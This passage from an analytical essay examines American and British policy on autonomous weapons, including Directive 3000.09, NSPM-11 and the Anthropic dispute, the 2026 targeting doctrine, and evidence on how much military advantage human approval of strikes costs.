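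How far the memorandum reaches is debatable. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads it as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Council on Foreign Relations reads it similarly in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, and notes that many people consider it a response to Anthropic. The text is narrower than these readings. It refers to a company's *capability* to prevent use, which clearly describes a remote off switch but less clearly describes a promise in a contract. A company that refuses once, before signing anything, has also not shown a repeated pattern. In practice, few companies with large government contracts will want to rely on the narrower reading.

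The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It justifies the new approach partly on the grounds that competitors have used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but it names no competitor and gives no example. This belief about rivals thus became one of the official reasons for overriding the moral objections of American companies.

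### Can a Chinese company refuse?

China has had no well-known equivalent of the Google letter or the Anthropic lawsuits. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages private companies to share technology with the army. Chinese programmers do sometimes protest. In 2019 thousands joined an online campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, but a campaign against the army's weapons would be much riskier.

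Chinese companies can still express reservations. In October 2022 the robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in a public promise not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In May 2024 the Chinese army showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia, and observers thought it looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the military. If that is true, its promise made little difference, because anyone can buy one of its robots and attach a gun.

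Some Chinese engineers and firms may also quietly avoid military work, for moral reasons or because they fear American sanctions, and outsiders would never hear about it. Russia's digital minister estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022, for many reasons, including the risk of conscription. The Russian army lost access to their skills but still went on to field drones that recognise their own targets.

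The countries do differ, but in what people can safely do rather than in how wrong they think machine killing is. The difference has also narrowed, since NSPM-11 penalises American companies for something Chinese companies could perhaps never do. Still, Anthropic could sue its own government and win before one judge, and it's hard to imagine a Chinese company doing either.

### Did any of this change what a state built?

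No case described here shows a state abandoning or redesigning an autonomous weapon because its citizens, engineers or companies objected. The closest case is from South Korea, where in 2018 more than fifty researchers from around the world announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university, over a laboratory it had opened with the arms company Hanwha. They called off the boycott after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But he also said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and if that is true, the boycott did not prevent any from being built.

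Some restraint would be hard to see from outside, because officials may never propose a weapon that they expect to cause a scandal, and a project can lose its best engineers without any announcement. American caution about attacking people without human approval could be partly due to this. But officers' distrust of the software also explains it, and polls can't separate the two causes. If public opinion does matter, the experiments suggest that it would stop mattering once a government could plausibly say that the weapons were more accurate or that the enemy already had them.

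Public unease also does little to restrain military AI that falls short of full autonomy. Jungherr and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept software that identifies targets for air strikes than software that attacks by itself. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covered targeting support for human commanders. A system like Lavender would offend fewer voters than a fully autonomous drone, although Lavender may have contributed to many more deaths.

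Companies that refuse military work do little to restrain a state, mainly because the state has other suppliers, as the Pentagon did in both disputes. A refusal would matter more if one company were far ahead of the others, or if the leading companies refused together. Even then, it would affect some weapons much more than others. For example, the makers of the drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine use cheap, widely sold computers and have not needed anything from Google or Anthropic.

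## Have the United States and Britain loosened their limits because of rivals?

The last premise is that a state which holds back eventually gives up its limits. The United States should be the easiest place to test this, because most people who make the claim are American and the Pentagon has had written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. In 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that envisages fully autonomous systems and began planning a new command for autonomous warfare, and President Trump ordered it to revise the rules. Two of the documents behind these changes mention rivals. But the American limits were always weaker than most people think, so the United States had less to give up.

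### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

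A commander can exercise this judgment by studying an area, deciding that an attack there would be lawful and launching a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement does not call for a human in the loop. The primer also states that the United States does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to "a number of news reports".

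The directive mostly regulates how the Pentagon approves a weapon. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Lawyers must review it. Then three senior officials must approve it before formal development: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces can field it, with the undersecretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

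Four groups of weapons skip the senior review altogether:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they shoot at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as electronic jamming against equipment

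Patriot and Aegis fit the exemption for defending bases and ships. Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive entirely.

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a model of tank and letting the weapon find one isn't enough. By this test, the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently searching for propane tanks, would be autonomous, and so would Ukraine's Hornet if its operators choose only the area. The Pentagon could still build either weapon but would have to approve it twice.

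Nobody outside the government can say how demanding the reviews are in practice. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons, according to the primer. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

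### How the rules changed between 2012 and 2023

The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contained the same phrase about human judgment and a similar double review. The Pentagon made administrative corrections in 2017 and reissued the whole text in January 2023.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Unchanged |
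| Uncrewed systems that lose their radio link | Semi-autonomous ones must not pick new targets by themselves | No such sentence, but the definition still requires an operator to select the targets |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed bases and platforms; no human targets | Also covers uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment targets only |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
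| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Five ethical principles and extra testing |
| Urgent waiver | Could not cover the legal review | Drops that exception, though another paragraph still requires a legal review |

Omitting the sentence about lost radio links probably changed little, though it looks like the most important omission because jamming is the main reason Russia and Ukraine want drones that choose their own targets. A drone that picks a new target when its link fails is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, so it still needs senior approval. Even in 2012, a developer could seek that approval for a weapon that didn't meet the conditions for exemption, so the old sentence was mainly a warning to designers about where the exemption stopped.

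Some other changes relaxed the rules slightly. American robots can now defend other American robots without a senior review. The 2023 text also says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which makes it harder to object to a weapon just because it might sometimes go wrong. But an approved weapon must now go through the whole review again if engineers substantially change its algorithms or targets.

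Neither version of the American policy forbids a machine to select human beings as targets. Both exclude weapons that do so from the exemption for supervised defence, but senior officials could in principle still approve one. Even the 2012 version, therefore, did not include the principle that a machine must never choose whom to kill.

The Pentagon's own news story about the 2023 revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023), said that the core of the directive remained the same. It attributed the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment. The mention of the security environment may well refer to China and Russia, but it is too vague to show that rivals caused any particular change. The department's structure does explain some of the text. For example, the job of one official who approved weapons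 in 2012 had since been split into two.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American forces follow a common manual, the joint targeting doctrine, when choosing targets. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it, so most of what outsiders know comes from Bloomberg News, which reviewed a copy. NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June.

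A new chapter on the future describes a shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is roughly the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. One sentence goes further, citing the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" as reasons American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

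Of the official American documents quoted here, the manual comes closest to supporting the claim that rivals are pushing the United States past its limits. But the quoted sentence is a forecast of what may become necessary. A targeting manual doesn't approve weapons, and a completely autonomous weapon would still need the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires. The manual also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

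A spokesperson for the Joint Staff attributed the new edition to a "multi-year process" that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future security. The previous edition dates from September 2024, when Joe Biden was president. If the process took years, part of the work came before Trump's return. But the Joint Staff has an interest in making a controversial chapter sound routine.

Bloomberg could not tell whether the manual reflects lessons from the war with Iran. The Pentagon approved the manual within weeks of announcing an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The strike could be used to argue for more human checking or for more automation. Outdated data reportedly led the military to mistake the school for a military site, and some targeting experts hope software could catch such errors by comparing targets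 with public maps.

### The revision that Trump ordered

On 5 June Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the policy every year. The order is part of NSPM-11, which also penalises uncooperative AI companies. In the text the White House published, Trump asks for the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and he doesn't instruct the Pentagon to remove human judgment. The memorandum also requires the AI that agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it.

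These instructions would allow a stricter directive, but the rest of the memorandum makes one unlikely. It calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, and it cancels Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes Trump's memorandum as ordering a "sweeping revision" of Biden-era guardrails.

The Pentagon's deadline for the update was 3 September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described it as pending on 24 July, and no reliable public report seems to establish whether a new text has appeared since. A law passed in 2023 requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the notice needn't be public. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of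 the new rules on AI may remain secret.

A revision could extend the directive's rules to more systems rather than loosen them. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the directive to treat software that commands drones as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without a human. The reviews would then cover systems that the Pentagon might otherwise not consider weapons. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to experiment with autonomy much faster, so the same revision could also speed up weapons development.

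Some members of Congress would rather put limits into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment and turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The draft leaves "appropriate" as vague as the directive does. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran some of the survey experiments on killer robots, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the next revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should legislate to keep humans central to decisions about force.

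### "A human is always in the loop"

The Pentagon says that nothing has changed. An official told Bloomberg in a statement that the Pentagon ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. An official told NOTUS much the same, and added that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

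The claim about the directive is wrong, because the directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons with nobody in the loop. The claim can be defended only if "in the loop" includes the person who switches the weapon on, but by that definition every weapon has a human in the loop, including the Israeli Harpy.

The statement is more plausible as a description of what American forces do. There is no verified American attack on people without human approval. Patriot and Aegis can fire by themselves, but the Pentagon may not count their software as AI, and shooting down a missile may not be a "critical operational decision". The statement therefore describes current practice, which is easier to change than a rule. Tan notes that some American weapons can act autonomously and are classed as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Changing how forces use such a weapon might require no new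 hardware, though it would require approval under the 2023 directive.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. The command is meant to build up the supply of drones and robots across all the services under a four-star officer. Under a memo dated 30 November, a commander must be nominated by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

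The command needs legislation, and support for it in Congress looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

The reasons Hegseth gave were mostly about money and speed. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He added that cheap computing, AI and commercial manufacturing had spread inexpensive precision weapons. He named the team planning the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in expensive armour. The command's mission statement promises cheap uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange", meaning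 spending less on a weapon than the enemy loses to it.

The mission statement doesn't mention human approval, and a command could buy a million drones and still have a person approve every strike. In practice, finding enough people would be difficult, since Bondar and Mande report that a single small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six. The command doesn't loosen any limit itself, but it will probably give officers a strong practical reason to want looser ones.

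### British policy

Britain, like the United States, has a policy that sounds stricter than it is. It said for years that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. But its 2017 military doctrine, like China's proposed ban, defined the term narrowly. The British definition covered only machines that understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon did.

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence set out a policy closer to the American one. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. To meet this requirement, people could supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on its operation beforehand. The policy therefore already allowed a British weapon to choose its own target, provided that somebody had decided where, when and against what it could do so.

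In 2026 the Financial Times reportedly learned that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This report's only source for that is third-hand, one sentence in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian article that relays the newspaper Vzglyad. The sentence doesn't mention a weapon, a document, an official or a reason for the change. "Allow" could mean a decision or an option under study, and "choose targets" could describe software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The sentence could even describe what the 2022 policy already permits.

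This is far too little evidence to conclude that Britain has loosened its limits, let alone that it did so because of rivals. The firmer evidence is diplomatic. Britain reportedly resisted a binding treaty in 2026, but a country can oppose a treaty and still keep its own rules.

### Did rivals cause the American changes?

If rivals caused the loosening, they should have acted first, but the timing fits this explanation only loosely. The best public evidence that a rival lets drones choose their own targets is the strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which happened after the Pentagon approved its targeting doctrine and a month after Trump signed NSPM-11. Officials could have relied on what Ukraine said about other Russian drones, or on secret intelligence, but NSPM-11 does not name any country or weapon.

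Outside experts have not settled how far Russia has gone either. Early in *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded drones that are autonomous from start to finish, but that Russia has come closest because it lacks the West's ethical and regulatory limits. Later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though they may have meant different things by "autonomous". Their case for urgency depends on the later claim, and readers in the Pentagon could easily remember only that more alarming one.

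China is an even weaker explanation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told a conference that China is six months to a year behind the United States in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. If he is right, the United States may still worry that China will catch up, but it is not having to follow a rival that has gone ahead.

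The change of administration probably explains more than rivalry does. Biden's Pentagon kept the core of the directive when it revised it in January 2023, almost a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Trump's administration faced the same rivals, but ordered another revision, promised an "AI-first" force and repeatedly dismissed earlier caution. In NSPM-11, it blamed "previous administrations" for "undue bureaucracy" before mentioning competitors. The comparison is imperfect because AI and drones improved a great deal in the intervening three years, and work on the targeting doctrine may have begun before Trump returned. But dangerous rivals alone were clearly not enough to make an American government loosen its rules.

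Limits can also weaken without anyone rewriting them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles are only guidance. The office that helps projects apply those principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. That staffing shortage is hard to attribute to competition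 with Russia.

The war in Ukraine influenced the new command. "We were caught flat-footed," Michael said, and he credited Ukraine with inventing the drones it needed. So the Americans were learning at least as much from a friendly democracy as from a rival, and they learned mostly that cheap drones work in large numbers. Reuters cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but people still steer most of the drones, so this figure does not support removing the human operator. Michael said at the same event that there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level".

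Jamming is a better argument for removing the human operator. The Congressional Research Service says the main expected use of autonomous weapons is in operations without reliable communications, and Bondar and Mande treat the radio link as the critical weakness of today's drones. This explanation is in a sense also about rivals, since they do the jamming. But it doesn't depend on their having fewer scruples, because a scrupulous enemy would jam American radios just as readily.

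Planned spending supports the same conclusion. Bondar and Mande report that the Pentagon group that took over its drone programme began in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for the 2027 budget year was roughly $54 billion. Even if Congress grants only part of this, the military will have far more drones than it can easily crew.

Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence for it. Arms and AI companies stand to earn a lot from that budget. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, belong to a Pentagon project that studies future wars. This gives them access to officials, but there is no evidence here that they or anyone else in the industry lobbied for weaker rules on human approval. In the dispute over Claude, Claude's developer wanted restrictions.

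### A cause or a justification?

| Document or announcement | What it gives as reasons | Does it cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 | Technology, departmental structure, security environment | Only in general terms |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI | Yes, for their capabilities |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Earlier bureaucracy, dependence on single suppliers, competitors' use of AI | Yes, for their capabilities and their lack of oversight |
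| Autonomous Warfare Command, autumn 2026 | Pace of war, cheap technology, cost | Not among the main reasons reported |

Of these, only NSPM-11 mentions rivals' morals, accusing them of having little regard for human oversight. The sentence in the targeting doctrine is about what adversaries' AI can do, and it would make equal sense if those adversaries had the same scruples as the United States. Rivals' progress may well have helped cause the American changes even if moral differences played no part.

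Horowitz's survey experiments suggest that citing a rival is also politically useful. An official who wants these weapons to save money would have good reason to mention Russia. Official documents would therefore probably cite rivals whether or not rivals influenced the decision. A record of officials considering a looser rule, rejecting it, and then changing their minds after learning about a particular foreign weapon would be better evidence, but nobody has published one.

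The defense secretary must explain any change to Directive 3000.09 to Congress, and that explanation might cite rivals as a reason. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what considerations were going into the revision, and had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that the discussion has to include what adversaries are doing.

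American officials have long described their restraint as conditional. They have said that the United States "may be compelled" to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Robert Work allowed for the same possibility in 2016. If the United States now fields such weapons because Russia did, that will be roughly consistent with these statements and with a policy that never prohibited the weapons.

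## How much military advantage does human approval cost?

Removing human approval could let a weapon react faster and keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, and could let one person launch more weapons at once. Each of these advantages matters in some missions and hardly at all in others. Most published evidence measures something slightly different, usually how well software flies or steers. No public test seems to compare the same weapon with and without a person approving its attacks.

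### Kendall's argument about speed

Frank Kendall, who as the Pentagon's weapons buyer worried in 2016 that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage, ran the Air Force from 2021 to 2025. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence conference in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He called time the critical factor on the battlefield and expected AI to act much faster and more accurately than people. He said a person could supervise the AI, an arrangement known as a human on the loop, but would also lose by intervening.

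Kendall gave no measurements, and he has since added conditions. In July 2024 he said the Air Force would keep its policy of "meaningful human control", according to Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who’s to blame?* (2024). Two years later he said that once AI is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", the Air Force should let it decide, provided that it is confident of this, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). Under that condition speed alone isn't enough, because hitting the wrong target faster brings no advantage. Kendall also has a stake in the subject. As secretary he was buying drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, and in 2026 he was selling a book called *Lethal Autonomy*. But he may well have seen secret trial results that outsiders haven't.

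His argument is strongest for missile defence. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes because some attacks are too fast, or involve too many missiles, for people to handle one by one. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports a newer example, which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave the Senate in May 2026. A space-based interceptor in the planned Golden Dome missile shield might hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. Spotting the launch and flying to the target would probably take most of that time, leaving little for a person to approve the shot. But such an interceptor destroys a missile with nobody on board, so a state can automate it without letting a machine choose a person to kill.

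Speed matters least when the target can't move. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone attacks Russian oil refineries, some of them more than 1,250 km away. Its operators work from a plan of 15 to 20 pages and a route of over 1,000 points, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. After that preparation, waiting another ten seconds for a commander's approval would not make the attack less effective.

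### What the air-combat trials measured

Dogfights are the usual evidence that machines beat people. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But the program always knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real aircraft does. In September 2023, AI flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. The Air Force called the trial a success but did not publish who won.

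Kendall later flew in an AI-controlled F-16. His impression, which was well informed but only one passenger's, was that the AI was as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. Both aircraft lost height as they turned, and whenever they reached the exercise's lower limit of 10,000 feet, the AI climbed back up and immediately resumed the manoeuvre. He concluded that the AI would beat a tired or inexperienced pilot.

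The trials tested flying, not whether a person should approve the attack. A human commander can decide that an aircraft is hostile before the fight starts and leave the turning and aiming to the software, which would keep nearly all the advantage Kendall saw. The state would lose that advantage only if it required someone to approve every burst of gunfire.

War games might provide the missing evidence, but their results are mostly secret. In its 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, but it has not released the results of the war games behind the doctrine.

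### One engagement with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A missile flies low over the sea towards a warship at 900 metres per second. The ship's radar first sees it 24 km away, just under 27 seconds before it hits. The software takes 5 seconds to identify the missile. The ship's interceptors fly at the same speed as the missile, so an interceptor meets it halfway between the ship and where the missile was when the interceptor was fired. They must meet at least 1.5 km from the ship, so the ship has to fire while the missile is still at least 3 km away, which is within 23.3 seconds of first seeing it.

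Each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. If it misses, the ship needs 3 seconds to detect the miss and can then fire again. One human approval covers both shots.

| Time taken for approval | Where the first interceptor meets the missile | Shots possible | Chance the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 km from the ship | 2 | 9% |
| 5 seconds | 7.5 km | 2 | 9% |
| 10 seconds | 5.3 km | 1 | 30% |
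| 20 seconds | Too close | 0 | 100% |

A five-second delay makes no difference here, since the ship still has time for both shots. A ten-second delay more than triples the danger, because the second shot comes half a second too late. With a twenty-second delay, the ship can't defend itself at all.

The effect of a delay depends on the missile's speed and the distance at which radar detects it. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 80 seconds to arrive, which leaves time for several shots even after a twenty-second delay. But if the radar detects the fast missile only 9 km away, the ship has ten seconds. It can fire once if human approval isn't required, but if identification and approval take five seconds each, the missile hits before the ship can fire.

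Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, proposes a rule that roughly fits this pattern in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Under it, Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could get waivers, and urgent defence would be exempt. In the example, the rule would not disadvantage the ship in the ordinary case, and the exemption would cover the late sighting. But five seconds is very little time to check a target, only a quarter of the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's names.

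A crew can also avoid the delay by approving in advance. If the captain switches on the automatic mode when an attack seems likely, nobody has to approve each shot. Kendall's argument is strongest for this kind of supervised missile defence, where American limits are already weakest because the policy exempts it from senior review.

### Jamming and the Ukrainian hit rates

The best-known numbers on autonomy come from Kateryna Bondar's report for CSIS. Small attack drones that a pilot steers by hand hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time, while drones with autonomous navigation hit 70 to 80% of the time. As a result, Ukrainian units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

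These figures come from interviews, not a trial. People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the software, and the army wants foreign money and parts. Bondar is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government (Nover, 2025), so she knows the subject well but isn't a neutral observer. Nobody randomly assigned the software to crews, so better crews or easier targets could explain part of the difference.

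The report's figures are not quite consistent. It says the software makes a hit three to four times as likely, which is right if the hit rate without it is 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be seven or eight times. Frontline operators also told Bondar that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50% of the time without the software, so it would roughly double their success rate. A good part of the benefit is therefore that the software lets an average pilot do better than an expert without it. Crews can learn to use it in a day or less. "Hit" is also a loose term here, because the drone may strike a tank without striking a weak point.

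Ukraine's purchasing plans suggest that the software works. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5% the year before, according to Breaking Defense (2025). An army short of money is unlikely to plan such purchases if its soldiers find the software useless. But in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, still described the AI in both sides' new drones as limited.

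Even if the hit rates are exactly right, they are almost no help in estimating how much military advantage is lost by requiring human approval, because the drones with the high hit rate required it too. As with the Bumblebee, a pilot confirmed the target before the software took over. The software helps even when a person chooses the target, because Russian crews jam radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of their most valuable equipment, and hills and buildings block them elsewhere. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit.

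Rough arithmetic shows why requiring approval reduces military advantage so little here. In combat, the software recognises a target from about 1 km away on average. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, a drone takes 28 seconds to fly from there to the edge of a 300-metre jamming zone, so a pilot who needs ten seconds to approve the target has plenty of time. But if trees hide the truck until the drone is 350 metres away, the pilot has two seconds, less than the delay on a bad video signal. The drone then has to attack without approval or miss its chance.

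Ukraine has also found a way to resist jamming without making drones more autonomous. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones rose from about a fifth to 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly. Still, soldiers who face heavy jamming every day largely chose a weapon that a human pilot controls.

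Controlling a drone by cable doesn't work against a supply convoy 100 km behind the front. Ukraine has used drones with a range of 30 to 200 km against such convoys since late 2025. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, judges that these drones have begun to shift the initiative in Ukraine's favour. It describes them as homing in on targets semi-autonomously, so people may still choose some or all of the targets. But trucks move after launch, and a planner can't approve a truck that nobody has seen yet. If the link fails, a rule that requires approval of each target makes the drone useless. This is the clearest case in which requiring approval reduces military advantage in an attack that kills people, but nobody seems to have published hit rates for it with and without approval.

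### More weapons per person

CSIS lists the jobs of the three to six people behind each small-drone attack in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone, someone watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander alone decides whether to attack. The team would shrink a lot if software took over all the flying and a human still made the final decision, but by one person at most if software took over only that decision.

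Human approval becomes a bottleneck when many weapons find targets at once. Suppose a hundred drones reach a battlefield within one minute and a careful person needs ten seconds per target. One person can approve six targets in that minute, so the army needs seventeen people, which is a lot for a small unit but far fewer than a hundred pilots. If the targets are a single column of tanks, one person can approve them all together, and the weapons would still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The delay matters most when the targets are scattered, moving and hard to tell from civilian vehicles, which is also when an army most needs someone to check them.

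Ukraine had tried swarms only in small experiments by the time of Bondar's report, so the military value of a truly autonomous swarm is mostly speculation. Meanwhile, Russia has relied on large numbers of cheap drones and hasn't needed weapons that choose their own targets. It launched over 14,700 one-way attack drones between September 2022 and December 2024, most of them Shaheds, which cost an estimated $35,000 each. Fewer than 10% hit their targets, yet the Shahed is Russia's most cost-effective weapon for such strikes, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. Most of the drones flew to a place that a person had chosen beforehand.

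Software can also increase the number of attacks while a person formally approves each one. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that AI helped American forces strike more targets in the 2026 war with Iran than human planners could have handled alone. The same operations included documented targeting errors. The United States apparently gained much of the advantage of scale while keeping human approval, though perhaps partly by giving the people who approved attacks less time to think.

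### What the machines get wrong

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery's own radar, and the Tornado's identification signal apparently wasn't working. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the system was reportedly in automatic mode, it fired by itself. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriots shot down these two friendly aircraft in a war in which they engaged only about nine Iraqi missiles.

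Campaigners sometimes cite these deaths as proof that a human must approve every shot. The F/A-18 case supports them, but a human did approve the shot at the Tornado. The crew that fired saw only what the software showed them, which was a missile. Human approval prevents mistakes only if the person has some independent information, and enough time and confidence to act on it. Otherwise it delays the shot and adds little safety.

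Newer software may be harder to supervise. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand and could work out afterwards why it had failed. A modern system is trained on examples, and it can give wrong answers with high confidence when the battlefield differs from its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on aerial pictures of Houston that does badly over Germany or Russia.

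An enemy can cause such errors on purpose. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage, and Bondar reports that developers have to keep retraining their models in response. She also says the software can spot decoys that fool the human eye, so deception isn't a clear reason to keep a person in charge. The risk is different, though, because a decoy that fools a program could fool every drone that runs it, possibly on the same day, while one that fools a tired pilot wastes a single drone.

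The specialist in UNN's article warned that a lost drone can also attack its own side. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that this risk is greatest when the link is down, because nobody can then call the weapon back. Jamming, which is the best reason to remove the human, therefore also makes mistakes hardest to stop.

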